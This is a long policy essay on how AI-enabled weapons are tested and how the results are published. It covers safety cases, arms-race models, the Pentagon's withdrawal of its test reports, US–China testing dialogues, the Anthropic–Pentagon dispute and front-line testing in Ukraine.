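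Britain has no close counterpart to the American director, who must report to Congress before full production. Its Ministry of Defence relies more on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The organisation responsible for the system has to make the argument, so a gap in the evidence should count against its case. In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires each main part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to higher levels.

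Naming a responsible person makes it harder for people to assume someone else has checked. But the army's senior officer for responsible AI works within the army and may face the same pressure as an American service's own testers.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. In an independent review three years later, Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". He also concluded that QinetiQ, which the Ministry of Defence had hired as an independent adviser, had endorsed the work without checking it properly. People at all three organisations had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

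In 2010 the ministry responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator outside the air force's chain of command that can restrict flying it considers unsafe. This moved the British system closer to the American one, since the owner still makes the case but an outsider can reject it. For an autonomous drone, the regulator would also need people who could run their own dusk scenes, because the owner's file might not cover ambulances.

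## Publishing results when rival states are watching

Foreign governments study an army's weapons tests, as legislators and regulators do, but usually with much less information. Suppose a satellite photographs a drone hitting a vehicle on a test range. The army may be studying whether the drone attacks ambulances, or training a unit that will soon take it to war. A foreign analyst would see the same aircraft and the same crater in either case, and couldn't tell whether the drone or a pilot chose the vehicle. The army may announce that the flight was a safety study, but rivals have little reason to believe it, just as they had little reason to believe that the CIA copied a Soviet germ bomblet only for defence.

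Rivals can see some signs of a test's purpose from outside. One unarmed drone flown by engineers looks less like preparation for war than 500 armed ones flown by ordinary infantry. Using the smallest test article that can answer the question therefore gives rivals less cause for alarm, and also limits capability spillover. But the evaluator often doesn't control the publicity. Scaleout published its own video of the Swedish strike, which could be viewed in Russia.

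A government that misreads a rival's test may cut its own tests short. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe how countries might field poorly tested AI because each fears that the others will do so first. They suggest that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. They thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, partly because military spending on AI was still modest. That reason is weaker now that the Pentagon has requested $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group.

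### A duty not to alarm rivals

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by the legal scholar Regan and the philosopher Davidovic, argues that a state developing AI-enabled weapons has two duties. The state must test the weapons rigorously and review their legality before deploying them. It must also develop them in ways that make other states less likely to feel threatened and rush out their own weapons without enough testing. Regan and Davidovic derive both duties from *jus ante bellum*, the part of just war theory about how states may prepare for war.

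The duty not to alarm others is a response to the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer and its rivals, feeling less safe, arm in turn. Regan and Davidovic think AI makes the dilemma worse. Nobody can see from outside whether a weapon uses AI, and any estimate of a rival's software soon goes out of date. States also have little shared experience with these weapons to base an agreement on. And if governments believe that the side operating at machine speed can strike first and win, they will think it dangerous to wait.

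Officials should avoid claiming a decisive advantage or announcing an arms race, although they may still signal enough strength to deter an attack. Names like "Drone Dominance Program" make this harder because they suggest such an advantage. Officials should also commit publicly to testing weapons before use, agree on definitions with other states, and describe how they test without revealing technical features. The United States already does something similar with legal weapons reviews, disclosing the procedure but not its findings on particular weapons. Later, states might let outsiders watch a system operate.

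The two duties can conflict. Rigorous testing eventually means flying the real drone in harsh conditions with ordinary operators, which is also what a rival would expect to see just before a deployment. Regan and Davidovic also recommend gradual deployment, in which an army fields the best-tested functions first and keeps testing the others, but a rival would see this as a weapon already in service.

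Another hope is that a public commitment to testing can serve as a "costly signal", meaning one that an insincere state would lose too much by sending. But any state can easily announce a policy, so the commitment meets this standard only if the state would lose something by breaking it. The American law that holds up full production until Congress has the test report is a fairly good signal in this sense, though Hegseth probably weakened it when he cut the test office.

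### A model of the race

Knowing more about each other's weapons would not necessarily make rivals more careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine this and finds that the effect depends on how much a small lead is worth.

In the model, two states race to be the first to use a powerful new military technology. Each starts with a capability, x, which stands for things like its wealth and military spending. Each then chooses how much to invest in safety, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety work takes effort away from the race, so a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety investment:

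k = x − s

The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity between them. With an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1, only slightly better than a disaster.

Research involves luck, so the state that performs better does not always win. The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. If State A's performance exceeds State B's by L, A wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−mL)). A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

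In a more decisive race, giving up the same amount of safety increases a state's chance of victory by more, so states usually take more risks. In the model, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1, where m measures how decisive the race is. With an enmity of 0.9, both states are fully safe when m is 2, but their safety falls to 44% when m is 5 and to 11% when m is 20.

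Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be more careful, but states that discover they are close neglect safety to get in front. In most of the races they consider, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge lowers the risk of disaster. It raises the risk when small leads decide the outcome. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the effect on risk reverses when m is about 6.

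### Two states with and without secrets

The arithmetic is simplest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose that capabilities can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, enmity is 0.9, and State A's capability is 1.52. If capabilities are secret, A has to choose its safety without knowing its rival's capability. In the model, A's safety is then its capability divided by 1.9 (1 plus enmity), which is 80%. If capabilities are public, A's safety is the gap between the two states' capabilities divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 100%. A wins in every row of the table, so only its own safety matters.

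| State B's capability | Gap | Chance of disaster if capabilities are secret | Chance of disaster if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.90 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.07 | 0.45 | 20% | 50% |
| 1.43 | 0.09 | 20% | 90% |

In the middle row, A cannot raise its safety above 50% without losing the race. At 50% safety, A's performance is 1.02. B could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 5%, but winning that way would be worth only 0.05 to B. Letting A win is worth the same (0.1 × 50%), so B has no reason to make that cut. If A raised its safety to 60%, B could win with almost 15% safety. That would be worth nearly 0.15 to B, compared with 0.06 from A's victory, so B would choose to overtake A.

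In this example, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs of states, is 38% when capabilities are public and 30% when they are secret. Even at this extreme, publicity raises the average risk only if capabilities vary widely. If they ranged from 0 to 1, publicity would lower it slightly, from 65% to 63%. None of these percentages is a forecast for a real weapon.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He had no such arsenal, but the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it pushed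 the United States to speed up its own satellite. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and did not set off a race. These cases are weak evidence for the model because they were picked to illustrate it, but the missile case does suggest that a boast nobody can check may be more dangerous than keeping a capability secret or proving it exists.

### What the model leaves out

The danger is probably nearer the low end for small drones, because losing a race to build a slightly better drone does a state little harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to take few risks over an ordinary new tank or fighter for the same reason. Losing a race to build a system that could find an enemy's missile submarines would do much more harm.

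The model also assumes that safety always reduces performance. That is often false for target recognition, since retraining a drone to spare ambulances can also help it find armoured vehicles. And it assumes that a disaster hurts both states equally, whereas a wrongful drone strike mostly hurts the people who live where the drone is used. A government may therefore care less about safety than the model predicts. In one extension, where the loser's tests can also contribute to a disaster, both states invest even less in safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

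No official in the model uses a good result to justify a purchase, and neither state can spy, bluff or choose what to reveal. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks, and reaches a different conclusion about close races. If two states are very hostile to each other and the one behind is fairly capable, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, so the shared risk falls when it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can encourage states to use it more boldly, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Soldiers who use a repaired drone six times as often create the same problem on a smaller scale.

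The two models differ on when a close race is dangerous, so they are a poor basis for a general rule on whether armies should publish more or less. In both, information mainly means knowledge of how capable each side is, but a real test report contains much more than that.

### Four kinds of information

An army can decide separately whether to publish its test methods, the types of failure it found, the weapon's performance, and the weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

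| Information | Example for the drone | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The drone must make 60 dusk flights near ambulances without attacking one | Everyone |
| Failure types | The drone sometimes attacks ambulances at dusk | Everyone, unless an enemy could use the failure to protect its forces |
| Performance levels | The drone finds 18 of 20 vehicles from two kilometres away | Testers, approving officials and legislators, with a rough summary for the public |
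| Exploitable weaknesses | A certain kind of netting hides vehicles from the drone | Operators, engineers, approving officials and cleared legislators, and later the public |

Publishing the methods used to test a military drone shows a rival that an army takes testing seriously, while revealing little about how good the drone is. It also lets outside experts spot gaps, such as a lack of tests in smoke. The effect on adoption is mixed, because a published standard is harder to lower quietly but also shows companies exactly what they have to pass. The specific test scenes should therefore stay secret.

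A rival might copy the published methods and build a more reliable weapon. In an earlier example, a rival used a weapon 2,000 times with a failure rate of 4%, which caused 80 wrongful attacks. If the copied methods cut the rate to 1%, the rival would have to use the weapon more than 8,000 times to cause more wrongful attacks than that. However, its deliberate attacks would probably succeed more often. Regan and Davidovic acknowledge this risk and leave each state to weigh it against the danger of rivals fielding unsafe weapons.

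Descriptions of how a system fails are the results most likely to slow its adoption. A legislator who reads that a drone attacks ambulances at dusk can ask why anyone is buying it, and allied armies with the same drone can keep it on the ground after sunset. Officials can judge whether a failure is safe to publish by considering who would benefit from causing it. An enemy gains no military protection when the drone attacks an ambulance, although the enemy might lure it towards one for propaganda. The same enemy would gain a great deal from learning that the drone misses tanks when it is jammed in fog. Someone outside the programme should make this judgement, since a sponsor will be tempted to classify any embarrassing failure as an exploitable weakness.

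Sponsors are usually most willing to publish performance levels when they are good, since these figures help sell the weapon. A rival can also learn from them how large the gap is, with the mixed effects described in the model. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calls the accidental spread of such information "unintended capabilities disclosure". The public can often judge a purchase from a rough summary, such as whether the weapon met its requirement.

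Sometimes the most useful thing to publish is that nobody yet knows how well a weapon works. In March 2026, the Pentagon's test office reported that it did not have enough data to judge the combat effectiveness of Dark Eagle, the Army's hypersonic missile. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports that the office did not expect enough until early 2027. The office gave taxpayers important information about an expensive weapon without revealing its range or accuracy to China or Russia. Those countries may have concluded that the missile wasn't ready, which could weaken deterrence a little.

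Exploitable weaknesses should stay secret from the public while an enemy can use them, but the people who operate, buy and oversee the weapons need to know about them. If operators do not know that netting can hide targets from a drone, they will trust a drone that flies past its targets, and officials in another service who do not know may buy it. Legislators with security clearance need the same information, because secrecy would otherwise let a sponsor hide the best argument against a purchase. Once engineers have repaired the weakness or the army has retired the drone, there is much less reason to keep the weakness secret from the public.

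### The removal of the American test reports

On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, the director of the Pentagon's test office, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports (Bloomberg, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, The Straits Times, 2026). The reports had often described weapons' shortcomings in combat and maintenance. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The department justified the restriction by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

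It is reasonable to worry that someone could work out a secret weakness from published failures, even if officials carefully sort information into four kinds. One report may mention that a radar works poorly in heavy rain, and another that its spare parts arrive late. Together, these facts could help an enemy plan an attack, and AI makes it easy to search for such combinations across hundreds of weapons.

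But this is a better reason to edit future reports than to hide those from the previous 25 years. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on 17 August that the office had only removed the links, and the reports were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the address. POGO then published copies. Foreign intelligence services had already had years to download the files, so the removal mainly inconveniences the public.

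Critics also consider the decision unlawful. POGO cites one statute requiring an annual report that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", and another requiring the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren recalled that Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible". In the August letter from Warren's office, the senator and Representative Donald Norcross gave Hegseth until 26 August to explain what analysis was behind the decision. Readers still needed a card to access the reports on 31 August, when Defense News covered the dispute in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

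The Pentagon had done this before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although journalists could still get printed copies. Thomas Christie, who ran the test office at the time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online and pointed out that the law already allowed a classified version alongside a public one. In 2026, Henninger's office could have moved the sensitive details to the classified version and left the rest in the public one.

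The law still requires the office to send its reports to Congress, so Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, seems to have overstated the case when he said in a Military Times interview carried by Defense News that Congress would have much less information without them. But legislators depend on journalists and outside analysts to pick out the important findings and make voters care about them. The committees are more likely to withhold money for a faulty weapon if the fault is public knowledge, which affects whether the weapon is adopted. Pentagon officials also blocked the public release of GAO's 2026 report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years.

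Rivals' reactions to withheld results are harder to predict. An adversary who can no longer read about a weapon's faults may assume that it works and hurry to match it, as the Americans did when they believed Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles. Some officials may welcome that assumption because they want adversaries to be afraid. But uncertainty about the weapon could also lead a rival to cut its own testing short.

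Congress may take the matter up again soon. Democrats will take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). But a new law that only repeats the old requirement might achieve little. In December 2022, Congress had already restated the importance of keeping the reports public, in a provision secured by Senator Warren (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

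### Shared testing practices

Governments can agree on how to test instead of publishing results. This would be a confidence-building measure, which reduces suspicion through openness and cooperation without limiting any weapon. Limits on military AI would be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but they have no comparable instrument for determining what a drone's software will do.

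In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 practices for testing and evaluating military AI, summarised in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). They had worked on it for nearly two years in a "track 2" dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between academics, former officials and other experts. The full paper is available from INHR, which has run a dialogue of this kind since 2018. Its participants have included a member of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University, according to INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025).

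DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), which seems to describe the same series of talks, gives the reason for choosing testing. In one role-playing exercise, a weapon from an imaginary country killed another country's pilot, and the players had to show that an algorithm had made a mistake. They realised that nobody would believe this in a tense relationship unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. The participants also differed on what counts as safe. A Chinese official once shocked the Americans by proposing a "75% safety level", possibly as a joke.

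Under the practices, armies should test AI in conditions as close as possible to real operations and look for new hazards before moving a system to a different setting. A longer text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), adds that teams should attack a system's design to find unexpected errors. States should also consider publishing their legal review procedures and their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and for judging how severe an accident is. All of this concerns test methods, the safest kind of information to share, and the list does not include publishing any weapon's results.

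It also proposes standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether foreigners should take part. A former American official told DefenseScoop that neither China nor the United States was likely to let the other lead such an investigation. The official thought each side needed some assurance that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed.

The experts reached agreement partly by leaving out specific numbers. The longer text requires errors in critical systems that use generative AI to stay within "negligible limits", but gives no figure, so the official who proposed 75% could sign it. Under many of the practices, governments need only "consider" something. Requiring realistic conditions may bring weapons closer to deployment, as any realistic trial can. The last practice recommends "caution, pause, and review" until states have more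 experience, but does not specify what should trigger a pause or end one.

No government appears to have publicly adopted the list, though some already do part of what is on it. For example, the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) published a guidebook on testing autonomous systems in September 2025 that anyone can read, including readers in Beijing. But the Pentagon had published its policy on autonomous weapons long before the experts met, so the list may not have influenced its decision to publish the guidebook.

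Governments now have more places to discuss it. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to open an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. In June the United Nations held its first informal exchange on military AI, which Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) calls an important development. The experts in Geneva who have until 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons could also use the list.

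A narrow agenda would probably help. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing channel for AI incidents, based on lessons from an existing maritime agreement between the two countries. Such talks do not require much trust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of Brookings' long-running dialogue with Tsinghua to the two governments' shared interest in avoiding unintended escalation.

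A state can still publish good test methods and ignore them. One partial remedy would be to publish a digital fingerprint of its test records before deploying a weapon. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the records that reveals nothing about their contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. After an accident, the state could show the records to investigators, who could check that nobody had changed them since. The fingerprint could not prove that the tests were honest or complete, and opening the records might expose weaknesses that an enemy could use. A state whose records showed that it had known about the fault behind the accident would probably refuse to open them, but its rivals could take the refusal as a sign that it had known.

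## Taking part, declining to take part, and testing in combat

These tests need people who understand AI, and many of those who understand it best work for companies and universities that are uneasy about weapons. Experts who join a military programme may find a fault that would have killed someone, but they may also provide the help needed to get a doubtful weapon into service. If they decline, the army may drop the weapon, hire someone less careful, or test it in combat.

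### Anthropic's refusal and its offer

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the guardrails for deploying them did not yet exist. He did not object to the weapons in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

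Anthropic had also tried to join a weapons project that winter, a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to control drone swarms by voice. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources, Anthropic proposed using Claude to turn a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinate the drones, but not to choose targets. It also proposed a joint programme to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. One source said Anthropic considered the proposal within its limits because a person could watch the swarm and stop it. The Pentagon chose other bids, including one from SpaceX and xAI and two that listed OpenAI as a partner.

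In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, described the talks in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said he presented the company with a series of scenarios, such as a drone swarm or a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. Anthropic offered an exception for each, he said, but he replied that he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the company had wanted him to call whenever he needed an exception, a claim Anthropic has called "patently false". In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people close to the two sides gave conflicting accounts of the exchange about missiles.

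Michael has a point that an army can't depend on a supplier's permission during an attack. But his most persuasive examples, a missile shield in space and a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones, both shoot at machines, so they are little help in judging whether Claude could be trusted to pick out vehicles in a crowded street. Neither interview, as published, mentions the research offer, and it is unclear why the Pentagon did not accept it.

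Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one designation as "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and contracts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had written the law to stop foreign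 sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

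### Would the research have reduced the risk?

In its lawsuit, quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic stated that it "has never tested Claude" for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei's judgement was therefore based on what the company knew about Claude's mistakes in general. Research that only measured how often Claude chooses wrong targets would have given his refusal stronger support, and Anthropic could have done much of it without the Pentagon, as Vals AI did with its fictional battlefield.

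But Anthropic offered to improve reliability, and if it had succeeded, it would have lost its most prominent reason for refusing. Amodei's other reason, the lack of guardrails, would have remained, because improving the software doesn't establish rules about who supervises it. An official who wanted Claude in a weapon would probably have cited the improved results without mentioning the lack of guardrails.

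Whether this would have caused more deaths depends on what would have happened otherwise. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. If armies would have kept such models out of weapons for years, research that made them usable could only have increased wrongful attacks by them, although it might still have saved lives if the models replaced something worse. But Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If one of their models was going to end up in a weapon anyway, a good method for finding its failures might have prevented deaths, whoever developed the method.

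Anthropic would also have had a conflict of interest. It sells Claude to governments, so in a joint programme it would have been both sponsor and evaluator. Its refusal put a lot of business at risk, which is good evidence that it meant what it said in February. But that does not guarantee it would judge its own product strictly two years later, with a contract depending on the result.

A decision rule would have helped with most of these problems. Anthropic could have announced that it would keep refusing until an outside evaluator showed that Claude made fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements, in towns and under jamming, and until Congress had passed rules on supervision. Showing this error rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 engagements without a mistake, so a week of good results on a test range would not have been enough. But a company that has announced a threshold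 in advance will find it hard to refuse once engineers reach it.

### Three views on taking part

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) makes the case for testing so that armies can field autonomous systems responsibly. It argues that armies will use autonomy in any case and that mistakes are cheapest to correct early. It recommends contracts that require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, shared simulators checked against reality, and operators who work with developers from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* covers an example that the report's author, Josh Wallin, gave at its launch. A DARPA air combat program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but in a real aircraft the safety pilots switched it off because of the unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers.

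At the same event, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said he expects AI to need updates within hours or days during a war, too quickly to send everything back to a central test site. He suggested training some soldiers as testers within their own units. He also warned that rushing weapons out to beat China is risky, because an enemy will find the faults. A year later, in a comment that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he called it "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current large language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Someone can therefore want tests that lead to fielding and still reject a particular weapon outright.

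People who hold this view should change their minds if test results do not affect decisions. A single case of a failed weapon entering service, such as the interceptors at Fort Greely, could be an exception. But if armies fielded weapons that failed testing about as often as weapons that passed, evaluators would be contributing little except their reputation.

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that proper testing takes much longer than those contracts allowed, and that the models' public results suggested they would not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. In a paper the same year, she and her colleague Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods with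 vaguer ones of their own and so making it easier to adopt military AI at a lower standard.

Honest safety work can make an unreliable model look acceptable. Suppose a respected laboratory spends six months on a targeting model and cuts the share of scenes in which it marks an ambulance from 30% to 5%. The laboratory reports this accurately, and a purchasing official then describes the model as "safety-tested". An army would reject a shell that exploded in the barrel 5% of the time, but the laboratory's reputation makes the same failure rate look acceptable in the model. Khlaaf supports testing and wants independent assessment of the companies' claims. Her argument is strongest against safety work by the seller and weaker against testing by an outsider who can fail the model. If a commercial model passed an independent assessment at the standard armies apply to other critical systems, her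 objection to that model would be much weaker.

Supporters of a ban believe some weapons are unacceptable however well they test. *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* comes from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty that would ban such weapons and keep force under human control. One of the campaign's main objections is "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data. The Red Cross has a more limited position. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough, and those designed or used to attack people. It would allow others within limits on their targets, area and duration.

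Test data are relevant to the proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but not to the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. A drone that never mistook a farmer for a soldier would still be selecting soldiers to kill. Supporters of the second ban may see a good test result as harmful because it makes the ban look unnecessary. If evidence from several wars showed that autonomous weapons had killed far fewer civilians than the older methods they replaced, people who want a ban mainly to protect civilians would have a reason to reconsider, but people who think a machine should never choose which people to kill would not.

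A ban is also some way off. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and a proposal by seven countries to start negotiating one failed in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". An evaluator who refuses all military work until there is a treaty could wait many years. But activists at the talks also said that armies had not yet deployed these weapons widely. If they are right, there is still time for a ban, and outsiders who help make the weapons work are shortening that time.

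The three views conflict less over a weapon that soldiers already use. Those who want responsible fielding need to know its faults, Khlaaf wants outsiders to look for them, and campaigners can use them as evidence. An outside evaluator usually has good reason to help test such a weapon. The case for helping is much weaker when the army has only a prototype and lacks the one skill the outsider would bring.

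Universities have more to lose than most organizations from taking part in military work. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a laboratory working under military secrecy may be unable to publish or to work with foreign colleagues. They still want AI researchers to engage with armed forces, mainly to help write the rules for these weapons. A university can help with those rules, and study failures in public models, without working on a weapon.

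### Prototype warfare

An army can learn about a weapon by using it in combat, even if nobody has tested it on a range. Some Western armies have made this a doctrine, called prototype warfare. Under it, an army gives soldiers small numbers of unfinished systems, lets them find out during operations what fails, and quickly improves or replaces the systems. *‘Prototype warfare’* (Hoijtink, 2022) traces the term to Robert Leonhard, an American officer who coined it in 1998. He thought technology would soon change too fast for mass production to make sense. Shanahan later used the term to describe Project Maven, which he led.

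The doctrine has real advantages. A prototype tested in combat faces an actual enemy and field weather, and its operators are tired, so the army doesn't have to guess whether its test resembles a war. Buying 50 imperfect drones and discarding them also wastes less money than spending 12 years on a design that is out of date when it arrives.

Hoijtink objects that no result can count against such a programme. In prototype warfare, a success justifies expansion, while a failure provides data and justifies a better experiment. A controlled test with a decision rule instead sets out beforehand what will follow from a failure. Critics who raise legal or ethical problems with prototype warfare are told that the project is only an experiment. The people most likely to suffer from a failure live where the army is fighting, far from those who decided to try the weapon.

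Her main case is a data centre that the Dutch army set up in March 2020 to practise collecting information during the pandemic. It gathered data on Dutch citizens, including protest movements such as Black Lives Matter, without a legal basis. When members of parliament complained, the defence minister replied that the centre was "experimental in character". The case is good evidence that armies use the word "experiment" to deflect criticism, but weaker evidence that criticism has no effect, since the minister paused the centre's work and ordered an investigation after a newspaper exposed it. It also involved no weapon, and the Dutch citizens affected could read about it in the press and vote, unlike villagers under a foreign army's drones.

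### Testing at the front in Ukraine

In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's technology accelerator, launched Test in Ukraine, a scheme that lets foreign companies test their weapons on the front line. Companies apply to Brave1, and those it accepts send their products and train the users online. Ukrainian troops then try out the products and report back. Brave1 was looking especially for air defences, drone interceptors and AI-guided weapons. Its head of investor relations, Artem Moroz, told Reuters that interest was strong, but he did not name any participants or say what taking part would cost them.

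Ukrainian units upload videos of their strikes, receive points for those that officials confirm, and spend the points on equipment in an online market. Manufacturers can therefore see which drones soldiers choose after using them. Early in 2026 Brave1 opened a data room, built with the American company Palantir, where developers can train software on recordings of real aerial targets. Ukraine collects the recordings for this purpose, so it is not trying to prevent capability spillover.

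There seem to be no published failure rates from Test in Ukraine. The available figures come from elsewhere and mostly measure success. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. For every 1,000 drones launched, at least 500 more would arrive, which is enough to change how both sides fight. The figure doesn't measure how many drones arrived at the wrong target, and precision remains low.

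Strike videos are also a biased sample, because a unit has good reason to upload a hit on a tank but none to upload a hit on a tractor. A drone that loses its way under jamming may leave no recording, and investigators can seldom visit a village behind enemy lines to find out who was in a burnt car. An evaluator on a test range can count every run, including failures, whereas at the front even the number of attempts may be uncertain.

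Front-line results also cover less autonomy than the publicity suggests. Steckler found that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one pilot, and quoted the head of a Ukrainian drone company who called talk of swarms "overstated". A typical AI module keeps a drone on course towards a target the pilot has already chosen. A company whose module does this well can truthfully call it combat-proven, even though the software's ability to choose targets has not been tested in the war.

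People outside the company bear most of the risk. If an interceptor doesn't work, the soldier relying on it may die, and so may civilians living near the front. The company risks some samples and perhaps its reputation, and its staff can do the training from an office abroad. In the earlier model, the difficulty of entry kept makers of useless products away. Here entry looks easy and a claim to have fought in Ukraine is valuable, so Brave1 has to screen out those makers itself.

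Hoijtink wrote too early to take account of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and her critique applies there only in part. Ukrainians invited the companies in, they are defending their own country, and many soldiers would rather have an unproven interceptor than none. But the invitation came from a government at war, and the people living near the front did not each agree to it. Foreign armies that later buy the improved weapons will benefit from risks that Ukrainians took.

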